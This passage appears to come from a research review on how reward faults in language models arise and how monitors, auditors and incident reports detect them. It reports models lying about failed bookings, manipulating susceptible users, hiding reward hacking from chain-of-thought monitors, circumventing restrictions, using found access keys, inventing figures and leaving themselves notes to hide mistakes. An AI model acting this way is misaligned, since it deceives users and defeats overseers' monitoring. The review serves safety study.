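Other differences make planted faults harder to find. Marks and colleagues and the AuditBench team trained their models to hide the fault, whereas ChatGPT mentioned goblins and flattered people openly. Some planted faults may also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a Qwen model smaller than the Llama model used for the main results. A model passed if it showed its fault in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so if an auditor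 finds nothing in one of the other six, the cause may be a weakly planted fault rather than a poor audit.

The training can also damage the model in ways that mislead auditors. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retested 80 published models that followed a hidden rule, such as when to recommend buying a car. These models kept 85.7% of the original's score for chat quality, but only 46.7% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Some had learned to answer only yes or no, so an auditor who asked for an explanation got none. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models on comparisons between answers, which did less damage. After this retraining, one interpretability tool tended to recover the rule better in the models whose general abilities had improved most.

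They also propose averaging the trained model's weights with those of the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

At q = 1 the model has the full fault and all the damage, and at q = 0 it has neither. Values in between can keep most of the fault while making the model behave more normally. Lower values could also test whether auditors still find a fault when it is rare.

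Some of these differences make planted faults easier to find and others make them harder, so recall on planted faults is neither an upper nor a lower limit on recall for accidental ones. A test closer to the accidental case would plant the fault by training the model on a defective reward, as Zhao and colleagues did with their programming checker. It would not train the model to conceal the fault, and the auditors would not know about the defect.

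## Experiments on faults that users and automated judges prefer

Users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, so a fault looked like an improvement in OpenAI's A/B test. Any monitor that resembles the reward can fail this way. If people or automated judges like a fault, the model learns it when trained on their approval, and a monitor based on the same approval misses it after release. This is correlated error, meaning that the reward and the monitor tend to be wrong about the same answers.

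A monitor's recall on an ordinary test set doesn't reveal correlated error. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 faulty answers before reinforcement learning. The reward gives low scores to 800 of them and high scores to the other 200. Two monitors each recognize 800 of the 1,000, but not the same 800:

| Monitor's errors | Recognized among the 800 with low scores | Recognized among the 200 with high scores | Recall before training | Recall after training |
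|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the reward's | 640 | 160 | 80% | 80% |
| Shared with the reward | 780 | 20 | 80% | 10% |

Training on the reward makes the low-scoring faults rare and the high-scoring ones common. In the extreme case, only high-scoring faults remain, and the monitor with unrelated errors still catches 80% of them while the other catches 10%. The developer won't notice the difference if it uses a test set from before the training.

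Invented references are one such fault. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that invented references can be distinguished from real ones only by checking them, a laborious step that preference comparisons omit. A monitor that doesn't check references will approve the same answers.

### How people rate answers that flatter them

The most detailed evidence that people prefer sycophancy comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of the actions in a set of statements about deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful conduct.

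The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit readers had blamed in a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot set up to be either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did.

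| Effect of sycophancy on average ratings | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict, author's identity varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Quality of the answer | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more, and they rated their likelihood of returning to it 13% higher in the first and third experiments. A developer relying on ratings, trust or repeat visits would therefore have chosen the sycophantic version every time.

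In the live chat, users rated the sycophantic chatbot only about half a point higher in quality on a seven-point scale. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, the published margin of error implies that a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic chatbot would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the other chatbot about 59 times in 100. That is still a stronger preference than the 55 in 100 in the business-plan example, where strong training made the preferred behavior common.

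The 2025 preprint contained only the first and last experiments. The published version added one in which an AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed a person had. Participants gave lower ratings to replies they thought came from an AI, but those replies influenced their judgment as much as replies they thought came from a person. Many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair."

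Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. This analysis was exploratory, but it shows that measuring what people do afterward can detect a fault that their ratings reward.

The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism more than liking for flattery. The study also measured participants' intentions after a single session, so it doesn't show how their relationships or use of AI changed later.

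Paid raters seem to have a similar preference. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes an earlier analysis of comparisons that Anthropic collected for training. Raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs. Replacing users' ratings with paid raters' ratings would therefore not remove the error.

### Faults aimed at a few users

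A reward can also teach a model to misbehave only with the people who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had a small Llama model, already trained for safety, talk with users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make approved answers more likely and the others less likely, and repeated the cycle several times.

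In one scenario, the model tried to book a flight and its booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give a thumbs-down if the model mentioned an error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another scenario, users who wanted to do something harmful approved of encouragement, and the model learned to give it.

Users probably wouldn't all reward such encouragement, so the researchers reduced the susceptible group to as little as 2% of users. The model still learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified susceptible users from background descriptions of their character, even when these descriptions didn't call them gullible.

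Averages can hide such a fault. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are in emotional-support conversations, and 2% of those answers go to susceptible users. If the model gave these users harmful encouragement every time, the fault would affect 20 in every 100,000 answers. If the thumbs-up rate on those answers rose from 40% to 90%, the chatbot's overall approval rate would rise by 0.01 percentage points. The change would be too small to notice and would look like an improvement.

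Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the fault. When 2% of the users in training were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Mixing safety examples into the training improved models' scores on these benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behavior.

OpenAI could trace mentions of goblins to a small share of responses because it recorded which personality each user had chosen, but no setting records whether a user is susceptible. A developer could test for the fault more directly by replaying a conversation twice, changing only a detail about the user, and comparing the answers. The researchers used such pairs to illustrate the fault, and the test could work on a released model if the developer guessed which details mattered.

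The results show that this kind of fault can arise, but not that any deployed model has it. The simulated users were much cruder than real ones, and the researchers thought only certain minorities of people would plausibly give such feedback. They found similar behavior after training Google's Gemma 2 models, but these, with at most 27 billion parameters, are also small compared with leading commercial models.

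### Evaluators who approve wrong answers

People can also approve a fault because they don't notice it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes wrong answers harder to recognize. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers knew which answers were correct.

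Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share of correct answers. With one of the reward models for passage questions, the evaluators accepted 41.0% of incorrect answers before training and 65.1% afterward. Their recall for wrong answers therefore fell from 59% to 35%, a less extreme drop than the one in the table above. The trained model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

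In the programming task, the researchers also measured how closely the reward followed human judgment. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests, and 0 otherwise, because evaluators usually wrote only a few simple tests of their own. These are the correlations with evaluators' judgments:

| Compared with an evaluator's judgment | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another evaluator's judgment | 0.63 |
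| The reward | 0.59 |
| Whether the program was correct | 0.49 |

The reward predicted an evaluator's judgment almost as well as another evaluator's judgment did, and better than the answer's actual correctness did. A second evaluator given the same ten minutes would therefore add little independent evidence, because a subtle bug that passes simple tests would probably get past both.

Later work casts doubt on the training results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the code that they say made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a longer version of the critique, they call their own empirical evidence partial but consider the bugs alone serious enough to threaten the conclusions.

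Carroll also co-led the study with simulated users, so the critics don't reject the general concern. They stress in their LessWrong post that feedback from paid annotators differs in important ways from feedback from users. For example, a model normally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary training weakens human judgment. The correlations for the programming reward probably depend less on the disputed training.

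### Biases in reward models and judges

A preference for long answers is one of the most familiar biases. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve of flawed answers that are long, assertive or sycophantic, and that training on a reward model built from upvotes produced longer answers of lower quality. A more recent paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), gives examples of reward hacking that include rambling answers about Christmas and cacti, as well as overly cautious answers with refusals and warnings.

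Users and automated judges can approve of an answer because it sounds confident or because it is vague. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that reward hacking makes models indifferent to truth, and that this leads to unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel wording and sycophancy. These faults are hard to recognize from style alone, because accurate and honest answers can also be confident or hedged.

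The bias toward agreement is the best measured in reward models, thanks to the tests by Shapira and colleagues. But none of these studies measures how often a judge approves the same faulty answers as the reward model, which a developer needs to know when choosing a monitor. For example, a judge and a reward model could each favor long answers on 30% of prompts, and those could be nearly all the same prompts or mostly different ones.

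To measure the overlap, a developer could collect highly rewarded answers with known faults, then report the judge's recall on those answers alone. In the example at the start of this section, the monitor that shares the reward's errors would have 10% recall on this test and 80% on an ordinary test set.

### Whether a different judge helps

In the experiments with simulated users, Williams and colleagues also used a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to remove conversations it considered harmful before each round of training. They tried versions of this filter with a general instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the rejected answers as bad examples. The filters often reduced harmful behavior, but no version worked best in every setting.

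The judge could recognize open encouragement of harmful acts, but models still learned this behavior from the borderline conversations that remained after filtering. In the booking scenario, the filter stopped the model from lying about the failed booking, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all. The judge often missed this subtler fault.

A second judge therefore helps most with faults that are obvious to a reader who doesn't share the user's wishes. But using the judge in training makes it a less independent monitor. Training removes the faults that the judge detects and leaves those it approves, so the model's remaining faults tend to be ones the judge misses, even if the judge's errors were initially unrelated to the original reward.

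Asking the same judge a different question can also help. A model asked which of two answers is better may prefer the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues instead asked a model whether each answer explicitly endorsed the user's action, and checked its labels against human ones. Their measure of sycophancy therefore didn't depend on whether anyone liked the answer. This method works only for faults that someone has already defined, and it can miss subtler forms, such as helping with a bad plan without commenting on it.

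### Whether delayed outcomes help

Developers can catch some faults by waiting to collect ratings. A traveler who arrives at the airport without a ticket will discover that the chatbot lied about the booking, so a rating collected after the trip would catch the lie that a rating at the end of the conversation would reward. But a user whom the chatbot talked out of traveling may never learn that the tool had failed, so a later rating might miss that fault.

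A delayed measure doesn't help if it still measures whether people liked the answer. Checking whether users come back a week later has this problem, because participants who received sycophantic answers said they were more likely to return. Asking users a month later whether they had apologized or resolved the conflict would be more informative. The letters in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues are the nearest evidence that such a measure could work, though participants wrote them during the study.

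Outcomes also take time to measure and depend on many things besides the chatbot. If people resolve 40% of their conflicts after using one version and 38% after using another, a developer would need to randomly assign about 9,400 people to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Many users won't answer a survey a month later, and those who do may differ from the rest. This method would have been far too slow to catch the April 2025 update before OpenAI withdrew it.

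Developers could also reward models for delayed outcomes, but models could exploit those rewards too. Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training rather than any protective effect of the longer conversations, and expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods improve.

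### Reasoning that stays on the stated task

A monitor might avoid these shared preferences by reading the model's reasoning instead of judging its answer. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether a faulty reward can be detected in that reasoning. They trained three open models, ranging from 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, on three tasks. For each task, they trained one version of the model with a correct reward and another with a faulty one, using identical prompts.

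| Task | Correct reward favors | Faulty reward favors | Hacking after correct reward | Hacking after faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing within a word limit | Staying within it | Exceeding it | 0% | 100% |
| Scoring two answers that people liked equally | Equal scores | A higher score for Google's Gemini than for Claude | 0% | 93–100% |
| Programming | Passing all tests | Passing some tests but not all | 11–15% | 59–67% |

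The monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read the task and the chain of thought but not the final answer. On average, it flagged only 18% of the answers that hacked the reward. In the writing task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the limit. In programming, the reasoning sometimes shrank to a phrase such as "Output code."

Yan and Hewitt also scored how well the monitor could tell which reward a model had been trained on:

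score = share of answers flagged after the faulty reward × share of answers not flagged after the correct reward

A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that flipped a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average score was 0.17, mainly because the monitor missed most of the hacking. Flags from a monitor that scores below 0.25 can still be informative. For example, a monitor that flagged 18% of answers after the faulty reward and none after the correct one would score only 0.18, although every flag would be right. A weaker monitor did even worse, but the stronger one did no better on the scoring task, because the models rarely mentioned a preference for Gemini.

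In that task, training had given an automated judge a strong bias toward one company's model, and the judge's written reasoning almost never revealed the bias. A developer that checked the judge by reading its explanations would probably have approved it.

The results were poor even when the prompt didn't explicitly conflict with the reward. When the researchers removed the word limit from the writing prompts, the average score fell from 0.32 to 0.23. This version is closer to normal use, since ordinary users rarely tell a chatbot not to flatter them. A monitor that could read the answers would easily detect excessive length, but it might miss a biased score or a program that fails only some tests.

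Earlier work found that chain-of-thought monitors had a different problem, frequent false alarms. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions and tested six open models. The monitor missed relatively few of the wrong answers that the hints caused, but the estimate of false alarms reached 54.7% for one model. Yang, Wu and colleagues calculated this estimate by multiplying the share of answers the monitor flagged by the share of answers that the hint didn't change. This overstates the problem if the monitor mostly flagged answers that the hint had changed.

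In one study the model is influenced by a hint in its prompt, and in the other by training on a faulty reward. A model often mentions a hint, which gives the monitor something to find, but it may follow a reward it was trained on without mentioning it. Good results on prompts with hints are therefore weak evidence that a monitor can find faults caused by reward training.

### Teaching a model to describe its reward

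Yan and Hewitt propose a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the fault in advance:

1. During training, save several answers and their scores for each of 50 prompts, every ten steps.
2. Choose the five prompts whose scores vary most, and have a language model write eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favor.
3. Add each description to the prompts of the original, untrained model, and keep the one that raises its reward most.
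4. Train the original model again, adding the description to half of the attempts at each prompt. Teach it to write the high-scoring reasoning and answers even when the description is absent.

After this training, the monitor flagged 85% of hacking answers, up from 18%, and the average score rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The models' reasoning now included the faulty objective. Reward hacking fell only from 87% to 79% of answers, so the training mainly made the fault easier to detect.

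The monitor also raised more false alarms, even on models trained with the correct reward. This was worst on the scoring task, where the description of the correct reward included an instruction to score both answers equally regardless of quality. The monitor treated this as suspicious, although the researchers wanted it.

For a developer, the description may be more useful than the retrained model. According to the description in the scoring task, the reward favored Gemini's answer regardless of quality, which is enough to start fixing the reward. OpenAI found the reward behind the goblins by similarly comparing answers to the same task, but it had to choose which words to look for, while these descriptions were produced without that clue. However, the faulty rewards in the experiment depended almost entirely on the unwanted behavior. A slight preference for praise, mixed with rewards for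 accuracy and helpfulness, would be much harder to describe from five prompts.

### Signals from internal activity

A model's internal activity could provide a signal that doesn't depend on users' preferences or the model's written reasoning. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor that uses this activity for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on a public collection of reward-hacking examples. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small network, broke the activity in the last four layers into simpler features. A classifier estimated how much the activity at each word or part of a word resembled that of the hacking version. The monitor flagged an answer if the average estimate was at least 50%.

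The researchers tested it on models trained on mixtures that it had not seen, with between 5% and 90% reward-hacking examples. They compared its decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers using F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Share of hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
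| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The monitor works while the model is still writing, so a developer could in principle stop a bad answer before the user sees it. But when the models reasoned before answering, the signal was strongest near the start in Llama and near the end in Qwen, so checking only the opening of Qwen's reasoning could miss much of the signal.

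These scores don't show that the monitor avoids correlated error, because they were measured against labels from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o approved a hacking answer that the internal signal correctly flagged, the flag would count as a mistake. The classifier also learned to distinguish two versions of a model, so it may partly detect the effects of a particular training set rather than hacking in a given answer. Wilhelm and colleagues used only one collection of reward-hacking examples and acknowledge that the method needs testing on larger models and other tasks.

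The study of misled evaluators gives a reason for caution about such transfer. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple classifier of internal activity, that had detected a deliberately planted coding fault almost perfectly. It did no better than chance on the wrong answers from their own trained models. The dispute over their training limits what this result can show about ordinary models, but it is a direct example of a detector failing to transfer from a planted fault to an unplanted one.

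## Incident reports, user complaints and system-card updates

Outsiders can use few of these monitoring methods on a commercial model, because they lack its conversations, training records and internal activity. They learn about faults mainly from five public or official channels:

| Channel | Who files | When | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| User complaint | Anyone who uses the model | When they notice a bad answer | One person's experience |
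| Incident database | Editors or software that follow the news | After press coverage | Harmful events and warnings of possible harm |
| Post-mortem | The developer | Usually after the repair | Dates, suspected cause and promised changes |
| System card | The developer | At release, sometimes with later additions | Test results and known faults |
| Report required by law | The developer, and in some places the public | Within hours or days | Severe harm or danger |

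### When users are right but a reward isn't the cause

In August 2025, many users correctly complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run its models, not to training. The first sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. The third sometimes dropped the most likely next word from consideration.

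| Bug | Start | Repair | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | August 5 | September 4, reaching all platforms by September 18 | 30–44 days |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | September 2 | 8 days |
| Dropped words | August 25 or 26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | About 10 and 18 days |

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Recognizing the problem took about three weeks from the first bug, compared with three days for the flattering GPT-4o update. The routing bug at first affected only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers made it much more common. Complaints rose sharply that day, but staff didn't immediately connect them with the change. In the worst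 hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

The share of users affected was far higher than the share of requests. About 30% of those who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even if each request had only an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong place. But the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong, which made their reports look contradictory.

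Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a bug could spoil part of an answer without changing the test result. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules then slowed the diagnosis by limiting when engineers could read the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs, especially ones that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Clio's usual summaries would have been little help, since they describe the request and not the quality of the answer.

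Feedback sent through the thumbs-down button or the "/bug" command in Claude Code was more useful to engineers than angry posts on social media because it came with an example. Anthropic says that users' descriptions of specific changes helped it isolate the bugs. It now plans to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

Comparing platforms can help distinguish a serving bug from a fault caused by a reward model. A habit that a model learned in training should appear wherever the same model runs with the same instructions. The second and third bugs didn't affect Claude on other companies' platforms. The misrouting bug affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service at its peak and always less than 0.0004% on Google's.

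The third bug also shows how a repair can uncover an older fault. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. Engineers removed it the following August, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and exposed a deeper bug it had been hiding. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its GPT-4o update, saying that changes had weakened a signal that had been limiting flattery.

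The first public notices made the incident look less severe than the post-mortem did. Willison (2025) noted on September 9 that Anthropic's status page described the Sonnet 4 problem as affecting "a small percentage" of requests for almost a month. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the affected models. Anthropic did not publish the 16% figure until the post-mortem on September 17.

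### Complaints that users don't file

Most users who get a bad answer never report it, but their next message may show that something went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find faults in past conversations from how users respond. The method doesn't require a list of faults to look for, so it could find new ones that annoy users. It would be much worse at finding flattery, because users rarely object to it.

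People who report a fault can also pick the wrong channel. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of security vulnerabilities within three business days, but its vulnerability policy excludes problems with model behavior, such as hallucinations, and directs those reports elsewhere.

### What incident databases count

An incident database collects records of events from many companies, so it could reveal a fault that several models share. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor that publishes AI-generated summaries of news about AI and classifies each event as an incident or a hazard.

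Some entries in the OECD's monitor describe risks rather than events that affected users. OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025) records a research finding that models can hide their goals during safety tests. OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) records a company's warning about models it hadn't yet released. Both are included because harm could plausibly follow. The number of entries about a developer therefore partly reflects how much it publishes about risk, and a company that studies its models closely and publishes its findings may look worse than one that publishes little.

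A database that depends on news reports is also late whenever the press is late. OpenAI counted mentions of goblins in November 2025, but press coverage began in late April 2026, so such a database would probably have missed the habit for five months. Even after coverage began, it would have had no evidence about the cause until OpenAI published some.

### A reward error found in training records

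In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed a reward error that users could not have reported. During reinforcement learning for several models, some automated graders had access to the chain of thought when scoring the models' work. If a grader lowers the score whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to stop mentioning it and keep cheating. Monitoring the reasoning would then no longer reveal the cheating.

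OpenAI found the error by scanning records of past training runs with a system it built to detect automatically when graders can see the reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, had received an early draft of OpenAI's post. OpenAI then had to find out whether the faulty reward had changed the models, whereas investigators of the goblin habit had started with a behavior and searched for the reward behind it.

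OpenAI found no sign of a large change. Giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a measure of how well monitors can read a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected. It did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, where the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the model's attempts.

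Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and thought the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have raised. The remaining worry is that these tests could miss a small effect. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree on 3% of attempts, so a 1% change due to the reasoning could go unnoticed.

The reviewer gives a hypothetical case. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scored, and lost reward only then:

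0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 1.5 in every 100,000 attempts

(The review gives ten times this figure, apparently because of a miscalculation.) With enough training, the model might learn to leave such goals out of its reasoning and keep the rest the same, which wouldn't change the overall measure. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the error suppressed something of this kind.

Whether so little pressure could matter depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately scored the reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any released model had. The scoring didn't substantially change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer finds this evidence compelling for those properties but suspects that others, including how often a model mentions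 a bad intention, could change faster.

The review also improved the disclosure, because OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing. But the evidence still comes from OpenAI, and the reviewer says it would not convince anyone who assumes the company reported it selectively.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. Redwood reports that graders could see the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The reviewer adds that two other causes may matter more than either company's error: a model can inherit uninformative reasoning from an older model's answers, and rewards on answers alone can change the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt found the second effect in their experiments. Scanning for graders that can see the reasoning would detect neither cause.

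### Incidents in a company's own use

Employees often use a model before the public does, so their experience can reveal faults while few people are exposed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes an unreleased model that can work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a technical restriction. This one often looked for a way around it, sometimes through a series of steps that each seemed acceptable. OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured the behavior, so the company paused internal use and made four kinds of changes:

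- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But it gives no rates, and the model didn't necessarily repeat its original behavior in each replay. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

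The post doesn't link the behavior to a particular reward. Rewarding a model for finishing difficult tasks could teach it to ignore restrictions, but a more capable model might also find more ways around them without any new incentive. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praises the pause and the candor but objects that monitoring doesn't fix a model that will break restrictions whenever it can. He thinks using incidents to find the underlying problem can work, but patching each one as it appears causes trouble later. OpenAI's training on remembering instructions does more than patch individual incidents, but it wouldn't fix a model that remembers an instruction and disregards it.

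OpenAI made such disclosures more systematic on September 16, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the framework covers unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, and an incident can qualify even if it is isolated or causes no harm. Employees flag possible cases, and safety and alignment teams assess them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI intends to inform the public even before it finishes investigating.

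The reports contain a few figures of the kind that outsiders need. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian account, gives these details:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions unrelated to its task into 27 summaries of its own work. The incident dates from July 18, and OpenAI discovered it 22 days later. The company saw no obvious reward advantage that would explain the behavior.
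- Another internal model used access keys that it had found in public code, then invented the figures it couldn't obtain. OpenAI discovered this after ten days.
- GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes left itself instructions to hide mistakes or other misbehavior. OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during Sol's training, compared with 0.27% during GPT-6 Astra's.

These rates come from training, so they don't show how often users encountered such behavior. The lack of a detected reward advantage in the first case is weak evidence that reward didn't cause the fault, since a small advantage is easy to miss.

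OpenAI also chooses which cases to publish. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and that officials knew but didn't disclose it. The company later said the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. OpenAI says the six reports don't cover all known cases and aren't evidence of how often misbehavior occurs.

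The flattering GPT-4o update might not qualify even under this broad framework. The model gave bad advice, but it took no unauthorized action and didn't try to evade oversight.

### What system cards say about causes and rates

Developers write most of a system card before the public has used the model, so its figures usually come from tests, as OpenAI acknowledges. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the company's Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page meant to keep results current after a card comes out. The page includes results such as how often models invent facts, produce harmful content or fail to block attempts to get around their safeguards, but these also come from evaluations rather than ordinary use.

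OpenAI has published some production figures in its system cards and their updates. The GPT-5 card gave percentage reductions in sycophancy from early A/B tests, and the GPT-5.2 update gave the share of deceptive answers in live traffic for two models. The October 2025 addendum covered a new version of the default model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview also drew on limited outside use, but to study the emotions the model expressed rather than to measure a fault.

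System cards mention rewards more often as a remedy for misbehavior than as a cause. For example, OpenAI used sycophancy scores as a reward when training GPT-5. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes training in general terms, saying that OpenAI filtered the data and used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before it answers. The card also lists calculator hacking, but OpenAI explained that behavior in a separate post, as it did with flattery and goblins. Someone who reads only a model's card may therefore learn how often a fault occurred in a test without learning that a reward was the suspected cause.

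### Whether the law would require a report

None of the main legal reporting duties applied when OpenAI released the flattering update in April 2025. Even if all of them had been in force, flattery alone would probably not have triggered any.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers catastrophic risks, which a California Assembly analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the threat is imminent, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The law's definition of an incident includes harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a greater catastrophic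 risk. An agent that hides its actions from a monitor is much closer to meeting this definition than a chatbot that praises a bad business plan.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final version, signed on March 27, 2026, aligns some key definitions with California's but shortens the incident-reporting deadline to 72 hours. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, while this one targets catastrophic harm. Sycophancy fits more naturally under consumer deception than under catastrophic harm.

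The European Union's AI Act has a broader definition. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include a death or serious harm to someone's health, even when the model contributed only indirectly. The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for the first report:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach
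- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

A flattering chatbot could meet this definition if it contributed to a user's death or a severe mental health crisis. The crises that Hill and Valentino-DeVries found among ChatGPT users might include such cases, but showing that the model contributed would require evidence about each person. The table applies the rules to three versions of the episode:

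| Episode | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millions of users receive undeserved praise | No report | No report | No report |
| One user has a severe crisis and the model contributed | Probably a report within 15 days | No report | Probably no report |
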